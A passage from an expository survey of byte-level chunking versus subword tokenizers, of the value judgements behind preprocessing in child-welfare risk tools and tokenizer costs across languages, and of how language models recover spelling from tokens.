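F is the share of positions that became boundaries, G is the average boundary score, and N is the engineer's target for bytes per chunk. Small parameter changes rarely affect F but do affect G, so training can adjust G. With N = 6 and F equal to G, the term is 6 if every byte is a boundary, 1.8 if half are, and 1, its minimum, if a sixth are. The term enforces the target only weakly. With a target of 6, the English models settled at 4.7 or 4.8 bytes per chunk, close to the 4.6 bytes per token of GPT-2's tokenizer.

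The main network can itself be an H-Net. A two-stage version groups bytes into chunks, then groups those chunks into larger ones, with a target of three items per group at each stage.

### How H-Net compares with a tokenizer

Hwang and colleagues gave all models for a given kind of text the same training data and about the same computation per byte. Their largest models used as much computation as a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters. One of them had H-Net's design but cut the text at spaces and similar characters by a fixed rule. These are the results in bits-per-byte, where lower is better:

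| Model | English | Chinese | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a BPE tokenizer | 0.730 | 0.740 | 0.338 |
| H-Net with fixed cuts at spaces | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.316 |
| H-Net with one learned stage | 0.728 | not tested | not tested |
| H-Net with two learned stages | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.316 |

Bits-per-byte slightly overstates the loss of tokenized models, but the two-stage H-Net also outperformed the tokenized transformer on other tests. It averaged 58.2 percent on seven English tests, compared with the transformer's 55.5 percent, and scored 66.3 percent on a Chinese reasoning test, compared with 59.9 percent.

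A byte-level model can match or beat a tokenized one at this size. The results are weaker evidence that it should learn where to cut. In English, one learned stage did no better than the fixed rule and put most of its boundaries at spaces anyway. In code, two learned stages performed almost the same as the fixed rule, so the gain over the tokenizer there did not depend on learned boundaries. The second stage did help in English, but Hwang and colleagues had no two-stage model with fixed cuts, so the improvement may come from the extra stage rather than from learning where to cut.

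The best evidence for learned boundaries comes from Chinese, which has no spaces between words. H-Net performed slightly worse than the tokenized transformer when it split text at space-like characters, but clearly better when it used two learned stages.

DNA has no obvious places to cut either. H-Net reached the same loss on DNA as ordinary networks with about 28 percent of the data. But those networks had about half as many parameters, and they received single base pairs, so the result does not compare H-Net with a model that uses a tokenizer.

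The English training curves partly follow Sutton's pattern. The H-Nets started worse than the tokenized transformer, but the one with two learned stages overtook it after 30 billion bytes, and the one with a single learned stage did so after 100 billion. However, the version with fixed cuts also overtook the transformer, after 200 billion bytes.

In *SOMBRERO*, Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to about eight times as much computation per byte, on a mix of English, German, code and mathematics. H-Net averaged 47.3 percent on eight tests, against 44.3 percent for a transformer whose tokenizer they had fitted to the same mix. H-Net still had an advantage over tokenized models at this larger scale, although commercial models are far larger.

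### Other ways to find boundaries

Deng, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *ByteFlow*, place boundaries where a byte adds the most new information. They use a formula called the coding rate, which estimates how many bits it takes to store the encoder's vectors to a given precision:

R = ½ log det(I + (d/ε²) h hᵀ)

Here the rows of h are the vectors so far, d is the number of entries in each, I is the identity matrix and ε sets the allowed error. Suppose d/ε² = 3 and every vector has length 1. The first vector adds ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. A second vector pointing the same way adds only ½ log₂ (7/4), or about 0.4 bits, but one at a right angle to the first adds 1 bit. ByteFlow calculates how much each byte raises R and keeps the 3,200 of 8,192 positions with the largest increases.

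With 600 million parameters, ByteFlow reached 0.86 bits-per-byte, against 0.89 for a transformer with a BPE tokenizer. Deng and colleagues then tried other chunking rules in the same network. Random boundaries gave 1.04, cuts at regular intervals 0.96, cuts at word boundaries 0.94, and a cosine-based rule like H-Net's 0.92. The choice of boundaries clearly matters, but people designed the coding-rate formula, and only the vectors that go into it are learned. ByteFlow's training also gives it a small advantage that it would not have when writing new text, because whether a byte makes the top 3,200 depends partly on the scores of later bytes.

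In *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning*, Dauncey and Wattenhofer (2026) treat each cut as an action. At every byte, the model computes the probability of a boundary and places one at random with that probability. The reward measures how much better the full model predicts the following bytes than a rough guess based on the encoder alone. With a discount factor of 0.99, a byte 100 places later counts for about 37 percent as much as the next one, which helps link each cut to its effects. Training makes a cut more likely if the rewards after it are higher than average. This method optimizes the yes-or-no decisions directly, but its gradient estimates are noisy.

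Dauncey and Wattenhofer compared the learned policy with the same network using boundaries copied from a BPE tokenizer. They moved each copied boundary one byte later because BPE boundaries, like the end markers that Gigant and colleagues tested, contain information about the text that follows. At 147 million parameters, the network reached 1.297 bits per byte with the learned policy and 1.299 with the BPE boundaries.

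The difference is smaller than the standard error of 0.003, so neither method was clearly better. Still, the near-tie shows that a model can learn boundaries about as useful as hand-made ones from prediction errors alone, without a vocabulary or a rule about spaces. The learned policy cut mostly at spaces, which suggests that the usual hand-made choice was already good for English.

The comparison model in this tie received only the BPE boundaries, one byte late, and still predicted single bytes, so it was not an ordinary tokenized model. A simpler learned policy, which ignored its own recent cuts, did better at 1.280, a clear lead over the BPE boundaries. This small change in design therefore mattered much more than the difference between learned and copied boundaries in the main comparison.

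H-Net's method scored 1.386 in this experiment, worse than the 1.376 for evenly spaced cuts. These models were much smaller than those of Hwang and colleagues, and their encoders were transformers, which had worked badly in H-Net. Rankings from such small models may not hold for larger ones.

### What people still choose

The main objection to this approach is that people still make many of the choices. Arnett pointed out that UTF-8 is one of them, and Minixhofer and colleagues agree that it is the tokenizer of a byte-level model, with a vocabulary of 256 bytes. It also affects later steps, because a target of six bytes per chunk means six English letters but usually only two Chinese characters.

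The target rate also affects what kind of units a model learns. Without a target, Dauncey and Wattenhofer's model would place a boundary after every byte, since that gives the main network the most computation. With a target of one boundary per two bytes, a small model grouped the text almost entirely into pairs of bytes. With a target of one per four or six bytes, it placed boundaries at the spaces.

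Neitemeier and colleagues set a target of 5 bytes per chunk for H-Net but got 3.95 with its usual settings, so they raised the weight of the ratio term from 0.03 to 1 to enforce the target. They also tried targets from 4 to 7 bytes and found that H-Net improved when chunks were longer than a typical token in their data, which was 4.6 bytes.

In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026) criticize H-Net for relying on a fixed target rate that engineers must tune by hand. They raise the target rate gradually from 5 to 6.5 during training, which lowered the loss of their largest model from 0.766 to 0.760 bits per byte. But they still set the start, end and timing of the increase by hand, so their method has more manual settings than the single rate it replaces.

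People also choose the training objective. These models learn boundaries that help predict the next byte on average across all the training text. A language that makes up 1 percent of the text contributes roughly 1 percent of the loss, so finding better boundaries for it reduces the overall loss only slightly.

This objective also doesn't guarantee units that make sense to people. The *H-Net dynamic-chunking pilot models* are 31 small networks, most of which differ only in the chunker's objective. Some, for example, add a loss meant to equalize chunking across sentences with the same content. The learned chunks matched morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, no better than random cuts made at the same rate. The networks had 22.5 million parameters and trained for 6,000 steps, which may have been too little to find such units. Hwang and colleagues had looked at examples from much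 larger models and concluded that H-Net does find meaningful units.

Some human guidance may stop mattering as models grow. Neitemeier and colleagues changed H-Net's blending step and added a loss that encourages boundaries where the next byte is hard to predict. In models with about a billion parameters, these changes reduced bits-per-byte from 0.670 to 0.657. In models with 2.2 billion, they made almost no difference, with the original H-Net scoring 0.6126 and the guided version 0.6128. This is what Sutton would expect, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

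A target rate limits only how many cuts a learned chunker makes, while a fixed BPE tokenizer also determines where they fall. But anyone can inspect the tokenizer's list of tokens, while the chunker's decisions depend on context and on the network's parameters. Developers who let a model learn its preprocessing may therefore make fewer assumptions but find it harder to check the ones they have made.

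### Have leading models dropped their tokenizers?

A new byte-level model has to compete with tokenized models that developers keep improving. Minixhofer and colleagues suspect this is the main reason few developers use byte-level models, so they converted existing models instead of training new ones from scratch. They started with Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. First they froze its main network and trained a small encoder, decoder and boundary predictor around it to imitate the original. Then they trained all the parts together on 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of a typical training budget. The resulting model, Bolmo, came close to Olmo 3 overall and beat earlier byte-level models of similar size in almost every category.

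Bolmo's boundary predictor, however, looks one byte ahead to reproduce the old tokenizer's boundaries with more than 99 percent accuracy. Minixhofer and colleagues did not train this predictor with H-Net's method because the model could have learned to encode the next byte in the 16-bit boundary score and pass it to the decoder that is supposed to predict it. Bolmo therefore shows that developers can remove a tokenizer with little compute, but it keeps the tokenizer's assumptions about where to split text.

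Speed is another obstacle. Hwang and colleagues estimate that H-Net may take up to twice as long to train as an ordinary network, partly because its chunks vary in length. ByteFlow always keeps the same number of chunks, but it still processed about 15 percent less text per second than the tokenized transformer.

In December 2025, Minixhofer and colleagues wrote that all leading language models still relied on subword tokens. There is no public evidence that any leading deployed model has since dropped its tokenizer. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2 by the token. This is only indirect evidence that the model uses a tokenizer, because a company could bill by the token and still give its model bytes.

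Token counts from July 2026 are more direct evidence for slightly older models. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* reports that one 2,888-character program file came to 681 tokens for GPT-5.x, 718 for Grok 4.5 and 788 for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude's previous tokenizer split it into 898 tokens and its newest into 1,178. At the same price per token, the file costs 31 percent more to process with Claude's newest tokenizer than with the previous one.

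## The case that preprocessing choices are value judgements

The arguments so far mostly concern which choices make a system perform better or keep it safer. Researchers who study fairness and measurement reply that performance can't settle every choice, because deciding which differences between people count is a question of values, even if developers treat it as a technical one.

Some harmful choices are simply mistakes. *Taming Technical Bias in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Schelter and Stoyanovich, 2020) describes a medical form on which patients may leave their gender blank, and software that fills each blank with the most common answer. Suppose 500 men and 500 women complete the form, and 20 men and 100 women skip the question. Of those who answer, 480 are men and 400 are women, so the software records all 120 blanks as men, and the data show 600 men and 400 women. Patients who skipped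 the question because neither option fitted them are also recorded as men.

Schelter and Stoyanovich call this technical bias and think it is clear that engineers should measure and fix it. Bias that entered the data from society is harder to deal with. They argue that nobody can verify scientifically whether it is there, because the answer depends on what one believes about the people in the data.

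### Three spaces and two assumptions

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian set out two such beliefs in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016). They divide a decision about people into three spaces. The construct space contains the qualities that ought to matter, such as an applicant's potential as a student. The observed space contains what an institution can record, such as exam scores. The decision space contains the outcomes, such as admission or rejection.

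Developers control only the step from records to decisions. In the formula f(x) = g(R(x)), the raw input x is already a record, so the formula doesn't cover the earlier step from qualities to records. Nobody can observe the qualities themselves (the construct space), so a designer has to assume something about how they become records.

Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions about records of people. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the records preserve the differences between people fairly accurately. The second, "we're all equal", is that social groups have about the same spread of the qualities the records are meant to capture, so a large gap between groups in the records must come from how the records were produced.

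Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for 100 college places, and the 100 best exam scores belong to 60 people from A and 40 from B. If the scores reflect potential, the college should admit those 100. Taking 50 from each group would replace ten stronger applicants with ten weaker ones. But if the groups have equal potential and the exam understates B's, admission by score wrongly rejects ten people from B. The exam results are identical in both cases, so the college can't use them to determine which assumption is right. Grades earned later at the college might help, but using them requires another assumption about what they reflect.

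### Whether a proxy measures the right thing

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, offer a way to settle part of this with evidence. They borrow it from social scientists, who often study things they can't measure directly, such as intelligence or social class. A researcher names the concept, called a construct, states how to turn it into numbers, and then checks the measure's validity, which is how well the numbers capture the construct.

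Jacobs and Wallach describe several kinds of evidence for validity. A measure should cover all the important parts of the construct, agree with other accepted measures of it, and not track things it should be unrelated to. A measure of bad parenting that mostly tracks poverty would fail on the last point. They also count the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity, because a score that officials act on can change the thing it is meant to measure.

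A proxy can fail such tests regardless of anyone's values, but people will find it harder to agree that a proxy has passed, because they must first agree on what the construct is.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since August 2016 to help hotline workers decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. State law requires an investigation of every report of abuse or severe neglect, so workers use the tool only for the rest. The model estimates the probability that the county will place a child in foster care within two years. It then converts this probability to a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering about 5 percent of the cases in its test data.

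The county does not always describe the score that way. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a web page from the county's Department of Human Services, presents it as an estimate of how likely a child is to experience harm within two years. But a child can suffer harm that the county never discovers, and the county can remove a child who would have been safe at home. The tool also influences who gets investigated, and investigations lead to removals, so its scores affect the outcome that developers use to check them.

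*The Devil is in the Details* (Gerchick et al., 2023), a study by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), examined the design of the version in use in 2021. The researchers had the model's weights and the county's records of reports from 2010 to 2014, and they altered one design choice at a time to see its effect.

One choice was how to combine scores. The model scores each child, but hotline workers receive a single number or label for the whole family, based mainly on the highest score. Suppose someone reports neglect of a five-year-old who scores 5 and whose siblings, aged 10 and 15, score 10 and 18. Under the county's rules, the family is high risk, and the county will investigate unless a supervisor overrides them.

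Using the maximum raises the scores of families with several children. About 15 percent of individual scores are 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, a family with three children would have a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.85³) of at least one such score. Siblings share much of their data, so the real increase is smaller.

With individual scores, Black and non-Black families were about equally common at every score except 1 and 20. Under the household rule, 33 percent of Black households were classified as high risk, compared with 20 percent of non-Black households. Black households also had higher average scores than non-Black households of the same size, so family size does not account for the difference.

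The ACLU researchers then retrained the model without certain features. They judged it by the area under the curve (AUC), a measure the developers had also used. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who was later removed than to a randomly chosen child who was not. Guessing gives 0.5, and the full model scored 0.739.

| Features left out | AUC without them | What the features did |
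|---|---|---|
| Juvenile probation records | 0.737 | Leaving them out cut the share of families with such records labeled high risk by over 10 percent |
| Behavioral health records | Within 0.01 of the full model | A record for the alleged perpetrator added up to 3 points to otherwise identical cases |
| "Ever in" features | 0.737 | Leaving them out cut the racial gap in recommended investigations from 17.4 to 15.6 points in reports involving five or more people |

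The "ever in" features mark a family if a member has ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits. Nobody can remove this mark. The jail feature applied to 65 percent of Black households in the data and 40 percent of other households. Removing all three groups of features lowered the model's AUC by less than 0.01.

Accuracy therefore gives the county little reason to prefer one version over another, and the researchers conclude that including these records is a policy decision. Leaving out features also seems to have limited effects. Removing the "ever in" features while keeping the household rule and the other features closed only about a tenth of the racial gap in these large households.

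### How the county and the developers reply

The ACLU researchers asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. Elsewhere, county officials have defended similar choices by arguing that data related to disabilities help to predict removals, although they have sometimes taken such data out of the model (Ho and Burke, 2023, *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare*). The officials also point out that hotline workers can override the tool.

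In ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's two lead developers, answers critics by saying she knows of no child welfare risk assessment, on paper or computerized, that leaves out parents' mental health and substance use. This is a fair point about common practice, but the practice can still disadvantage parents with disabilities.

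In a 2017 footnote, the developers described one cutoff for selecting features as "rather arbitrary". Youth Today's *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities* reports their explanation that the footnote concerned an early exploration of more than 800 features. The developers also left criminal history and ZIP codes out of the Los Angeles County tool because residents worried about racial bias, but kept using such data in the Pittsburgh area. That difference is hard to explain on technical grounds alone.

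The county's best evidence is about what happened after it introduced the tool. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarizes a Stanford study that compared children reported before August 2016 with children reported from October 2019 to March 2021. The gap between Black and white children narrowed by 32 percent for investigations and 92 percent for opened cases, and the gap in removals within six months disappeared. Only the change in opened cases was statistically significant. An independent study of the county by Rittenhouse and colleagues found significant reductions in the gap of 46 percent for investigations, 91 percent for opened cases and 73 percent for removals within three months.

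These studies compare the tool, along with other policy changes made in the same years, to hotline workers' earlier practice, whereas the ACLU researchers compare versions of the tool to one another. Both sets of results can be right, because a tool may narrow an old gap and still leave a larger gap than another design would.

### A proxy chosen because it was easy to predict

A child-welfare system in Latin America shows more directly how convenience can decide what a model predicts. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe an audit of the system that their organization, Eticas, carried out in 2019 and 2020. They can't name the country because of confidentiality obligations. The model scores 3.9 million children using 280 variables from sources such as the census, schools and criminal records. Each month, local offices in pilot areas receive a list of children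 to prioritize, with alerts for the 5 percent at highest estimated risk.

The model was meant to find children whose rights were at risk. No database records that directly, so the model had to predict a proxy instead. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that five candidates were tested during development. The one chosen was entry into a protection program that separates a child from the family. They found that it was chosen because the model could predict it best, although other candidates may have been closer to the model's purpose.

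The easiest proxy to predict may be a poor one. Officials base separation decisions partly on the kinds of facts that databases contain, so a model trained on those databases can predict the decisions well. But mistreatment that no official has noticed leaves little trace in those records. Many children suffer severe violations without ever entering a separation program, because the program is full, a judge decides against it, or the agency never hears of them. A model trained to predict separations therefore directs caseworkers to children who resemble the agency's past cases.

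The model had a high AUC of 0.94. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say this figure is inflated because only about 3 in 1,000 children are separated, but strictly speaking, AUC doesn't depend on how rare an outcome is. Their better objection is that AUC doesn't measure how the model performs at the threshold that triggers alerts. At that threshold, the model detected 73 percent of the children who were later separated. Among 100,000 children, about 300 would be separated. If 5,000 received alerts, the model would detect 219 of the 300 and miss 81. Fewer than one alert in twenty would concern a child who was later separated, though some of the other families might still need help.

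The choice of features raised further problems. The developers included 40 variables about mothers and only 15 about fathers. They deliberately left out whether a child was indigenous, but indigenous children still received higher predicted risk, as expected from theorems on omitted attributes. This gap does not prove the predictions wrong, because the groups may really differ in how often the state separates families. But because the model's variables did not include indigenous status, nobody could use them to monitor the gap.

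The system scored children aged 16 and 17 and children without information about their parents, even though both groups were missing from the training and test data.

### Units of text and the cost of a language

A tokenizer can treat people unequally even when it loses no information, because companies usually charge by the token and a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) compared translations of the same text and found that some needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others. At that ratio, a user charged by the token pays 15 times as much for the same content, and a model that can process 150 pages in one language can process only 10 in the other.

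Petrov and colleagues found that byte-level and character-level models also have more than fourfold gaps between some languages, because standards such as UTF-8 use more bytes per character for some scripts.

Later figures show that developers can reduce the gap if they choose to. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, it published token counts for a short greeting in 20 languages, using its previous tokenizer and a new one with about twice the vocabulary:

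| Language | Previous tokenizer | GPT-4o's tokenizer | Ratio to English, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| Chinese | 34 | 24 | 1.3, 1.0 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 3.3, 1.3 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 | 5.4, 1.4 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 | 5.9, 1.9 |

These figures come from a single greeting, which is a small sample, and OpenAI picked the languages. They leave out languages with far fewer speakers online, for which Petrov and colleagues found the worst ratios.

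A vocabulary has a limited number of places, so somebody has to decide how to share them out. Suppose 95 of every 100 requests are in English and 5 are in Gujarati. A change to the vocabulary that saves one token per English request and adds 15 per Gujarati request saves 95 tokens and adds 75 for every 100 requests. It lowers the average number of tokens per request but makes the service much more expensive for Gujarati speakers. Whether to accept that depends on whether the developer cares about the average or about equal treatment, and nobody can settle this by testing the tokenizer.

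Alqahtani and colleagues argue that tokenizer design is a governance decision. If a reused tokenizer serves a language badly, it disadvantages people who write in that language on every request, for as long as the model is in service. They say the longer sequences that result reduce the performance of even large models, contrary to the usual reply that a large model can make up for poor token boundaries. They also warn that tokenizers often split names and other identity terms from underrepresented regions into too many pieces, which makes it harder for models to recognize them.

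They accept that reusing a tokenizer instead of training a new one is often reasonable, if developers test whether the old vocabulary suits the new purpose. They want developers to report the number of tokens per thousand characters in each language, which anyone can measure on a finished model. Their article contains no new experiments. Its point about cost follows from the token counts, but its claim that better tokenizers would also make models' answers fairer needs experimental evidence.

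### Trying every reasonable combination

If several designs are defensible, readers need to know how much the results depend on the one the developers picked, but they seldom find out. Sauer and colleagues explain that people who build prediction models often try different preprocessing options informally, without realizing that this is a form of tuning. When their evaluation doesn't account for this tuning, the model may appear more accurate than it is.

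Multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, makes these choices visible. Researchers list the reasonable options at each step, train and test a model for every combination, and report the full range of results. Three ways of filling in missing values, two ways of scaling income, four sets of features and two cutoffs give 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 48 combinations, and ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) applied the method to algorithmic fairness in *One Model Many Scores*. They trained models to predict which people in US survey data had public health insurance, varying both how they built each model and how they evaluated it, for example which people they counted in the test. They found that evaluation choices alone could give the same model vastly different fairness scores. A developer who wanted a discriminatory model to look fair could therefore search for a favourable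 way to test it without changing the model.

The ACLU researchers did something similar on a small scale for the AFST. They combined different ways of presenting scores with different ways of counting outcomes to produce six versions of the same evaluation. The tool often did best when they measured it child by child, as the county had. It sometimes did worse, with larger racial differences, when they measured it by household, which is closer to how workers use it.

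The method covers only the options somebody thinks to include. No combination would have included unreported mistreatment in the Latin American model, because no agency had data on it. The method is also impractical for large language models, which cost too much to train hundreds of times. And people can use the spread of results to see how much a choice matters, but not to decide which option to take.

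### Writing the assumptions down

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this thinking compulsory. Article 10(2) requires providers of high-risk systems to have suitable practices for managing their training, validation and testing data. These practices cover design choices, the origin of the data, and preparation steps such as labeling and cleaning. Point (d) adds the formulation of assumptions, in particular about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". Other points require providers to look for likely biases and gaps in the data. If a high-risk system used removal from home as a proxy for harm, its provider would have to state that assumption.

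These duties do not apply yet. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Providers will have to keep detailed documentation for the authorities, but they will not have to publish all of it.

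One objection is that every system has to make such choices. Hotline workers without a model also decide which facts about a family matter, and they may do so less consistently and without writing anything down. According to Allegheny County DHS, the AFST's ethics reviewers held that not using the most accurate measure would raise ethical issues. This objection is a good answer to the view that value judgements are a reason to have no model. It is a much weaker defence of particular features of the AFST, because the ACLU researchers found versions that were almost as accurate.

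Another objection is that stating an assumption does not change it. Allegheny County has published far more than most agencies, including a 241-page report with the model's variables, but Youth Today reports that officials would not tell one couple what score the tool had given their family. Public consultation had limits too. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines the county's documents on the tool, which mention six meetings with the community. At such meetings, people discussed whether the tool would collect or share new data, and presenters assured them that it used only data the county already had. A separate evaluation lists caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups and a judge among the outside parties involved, but not parents.

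In the Latin American case, even a full audit had no visible effect. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020 and recommended, among other things, that every user should learn what the model really predicts. The institutions that commissioned the report never released it, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not know whether anyone followed the advice.

Disclosure has had more effect where outsiders could examine a system and pressure its owners. The Associated Press obtained records of the variables behind the AFST and similar tools and reported on their possible biases in April 2022. Ho and Burke write that federal civil rights lawyers then began looking into the Allegheny tool, and that Oregon dropped its own algorithm over concerns about racial equity.

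## Can a language model recover what its tokenizer hides?

Critics and defenders of fixed tokenizers disagree partly about how much a model can work out for itself. Because BPE merging is lossless, a model could in principle learn every fact about letters, digits and word boundaries. But it has to infer these facts from its training data, while a byte-level model receives them directly.

### What the model receives

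Gemma4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, uses a tokenizer that cuts "undeclared" into "unde", "cl" and "ared". The model receives three ID numbers instead of ten letters. It uses each ID to look up an embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model answered 11 when asked for the length of this word. To get 10, it would have had to learn that the tokens have 4, 2 and 4 letters, and then add those numbers.

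Long numbers raise a similar problem. The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so "1000000" becomes "100", "000" and "0". The value of the token "100" depends on how many digits follow it. It stands for a million here but for a thousand in "1000", which becomes "100" and "0". Many tokenizers also have one token for "hello" and an unrelated one for "hello" with a space before it.

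Ordinary text contains clues to the spelling that a tokenizer hides. A typo, a capital letter or a missing space changes how the tokenizer splits a familiar word, so the model receives nearly the same word as different sets of tokens. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) cites research by Kaushal and Mahowald that attributes models' knowledge of spelling to this variation.

### How much spelling models learn

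In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) looked for spelling information inside 16 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict properties such as a word's last letter from a model's internal numbers, and tested each probe on words it had not been trained on.

The models first received a sentence containing no question about spelling: "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." At the word itself, the probe identified the last letter more accurately than a baseline that used only the word's length and the set of letters in it. The probe beat the baseline in all 16 models, by an average of 31 percentage points. About 70 percent of this advantage was already present in the embeddings, before the rest of the network processed them.

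When the prompt asked for the last letter, more information appeared in the later layers at the position where the model was about to answer, and the amount added grew with model size. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, the probe's advantage was 31 points at the word and 26 at the answer position. In phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, it was 34 points at the word and 43 at the answer position. Larger models therefore seem to do more than look up stored spelling, but Acharya and colleagues could not determine whether the models compute something new or only make the information easier to decode with the probe.

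For word length, however, the probe failed at the word itself but succeeded at the answer position when the prompt included a request for the length. Models apparently compute length only when the task requires it.

### Counting characters along a line

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so experiments that change a model's internal state give stronger evidence. In October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published such experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how the model predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line width, using ordinary prose rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

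Gurnee and colleagues traced how the model predicts line breaks. It adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last break and estimates the maximum line width from earlier lines. Several attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions, compare the two to estimate how many characters are left on the line. The model then compares that estimate with the length of the word it is about to write.

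A linear regression recovered the character count from the model's internal numbers after the first layer, explaining 98.5 percent of the variation. Gurnee and colleagues then took a 42-character line and replaced the model's internal count with the average for other lengths. This changed whether the model predicted a line break. Deleting the count made predictions much worse only where a line break came next.

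The count is approximate at this stage. A probe that predicted it as a single number from 1 to 150 was typically off by 5 characters. Later parts of the network combine several estimates to compute the remaining space more precisely.

Training text is full of line breaks, which a model can predict better if it can count characters. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a small transformer trained only on this task. Its internal character count formed suddenly during training, just as its predictions became accurate. Models may be worse at counting how many times a letter occurs in a word because predicting text seldom requires it.

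### Reading words cut in unfamiliar ways

Most vocabularies allow several ways to write the same word. The token for "cat" could also be "c" and "at", or three single letters, but the tokenizer always chooses the same one. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave models the other versions, which the models had not met in training. They used 20 benchmarks and calculated how much of its normal performance each model kept:

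| Model | Words cut at random into smaller tokens | Words cut into single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

All three models had been trained to follow instructions. Models without that training produced garbled text, with words like "Yoou" and "haviin". Zheng and colleagues think these models understood much of the input but treated the unusual token splits as misspellings and continued in the same style. Instruction training teaches a model to answer in its own style rather than continue in the style of the input.

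*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies part of the mechanism. When a model receives a word as single characters, its internal states come to resemble those for the usual word token. When Yang and colleagues blocked attention between the characters of each word in the early layers, both this resemblance and the model's performance dropped substantially.

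*Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, an online overview of this research, reports that a follow-up study by Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) found models less consistent in languages whose words usually take more tokens than English ones. In another follow-up, Steger and colleagues (2026) improved both performance and consistency by fine-tuning on text split into tokens in randomly varied ways. The overview also describes the ability as underdeveloped in most models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, and reports no known evidence on whether the largest models remain sensitive to unusual splits.

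### Why models miscount letters

Tokens do not seem to be the only reason models miscount letters. Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct how often the most common letter occurred in words that are normally one token each. Accuracy was 66.5 percent with the usual tokens and 73.5 percent with single letters, although the unfamiliar single-letter format may have caused some of the remaining errors.

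Uzan and Pinter reached a similar conclusion by comparing many words. They tested seven models, all now old, on words of 4 to 10 characters. Accuracy at counting a letter had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the word (−0.05 on average), and a stronger one with the letter's true count (−0.31) and the word's length (−0.21). GPT-4o, the best of the seven, counted correctly 89 percent of the time but found the position of a letter's last occurrence only 63 percent of the time. On that second task, its accuracy fell most clearly as the token containing the letter got longer. Models seem to learn which letters a token contains more easily than where those letters are.

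Small models can also miscount when the tokenizer hides nothing. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested sequences of exactly ten tokens, in which the tokenizer did not merge the repeated items. Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8, while Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were always right. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), every model counted lists of random strings more accurately than the comparison lists, although each random string took about four times as many tokens as a comparison item.

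Tokens still cause some of the errors. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes models whose embeddings include each token's spelling. Adding the spelling raised accuracy by 14.8 points on counting letters and 5.9 points on locating them. The models still did not learn to spell backwards. When asked to reverse "wheat", they wrote "wheat" instead of "taehw".

Larni and colleagues measured a related skill, giving the length of a whole word, in eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models gave the correct length for 97.7 percent of single-token English words, but for only 46.2 percent of those with six or more tokens. Words with more tokens are also longer, so these results don't separate the effect of tokenization from the effect of word length.

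Their comparison of English words with random strings of the same length is better evidence. The random strings were less familiar, but tokenizers cut them into shorter pieces, with 1.9 characters per token instead of 3.2. Across all tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those 25. Where the difference was large enough to detect, having fewer letters hidden in each token apparently helped more than familiarity did.

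### The same characters with and without their own token

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the probability a model gives a string depends on whether the string has its own token. Comparing strings inside and outside the vocabulary would be misleading, because those inside are more common. Training a new model for every string would take too much compute.

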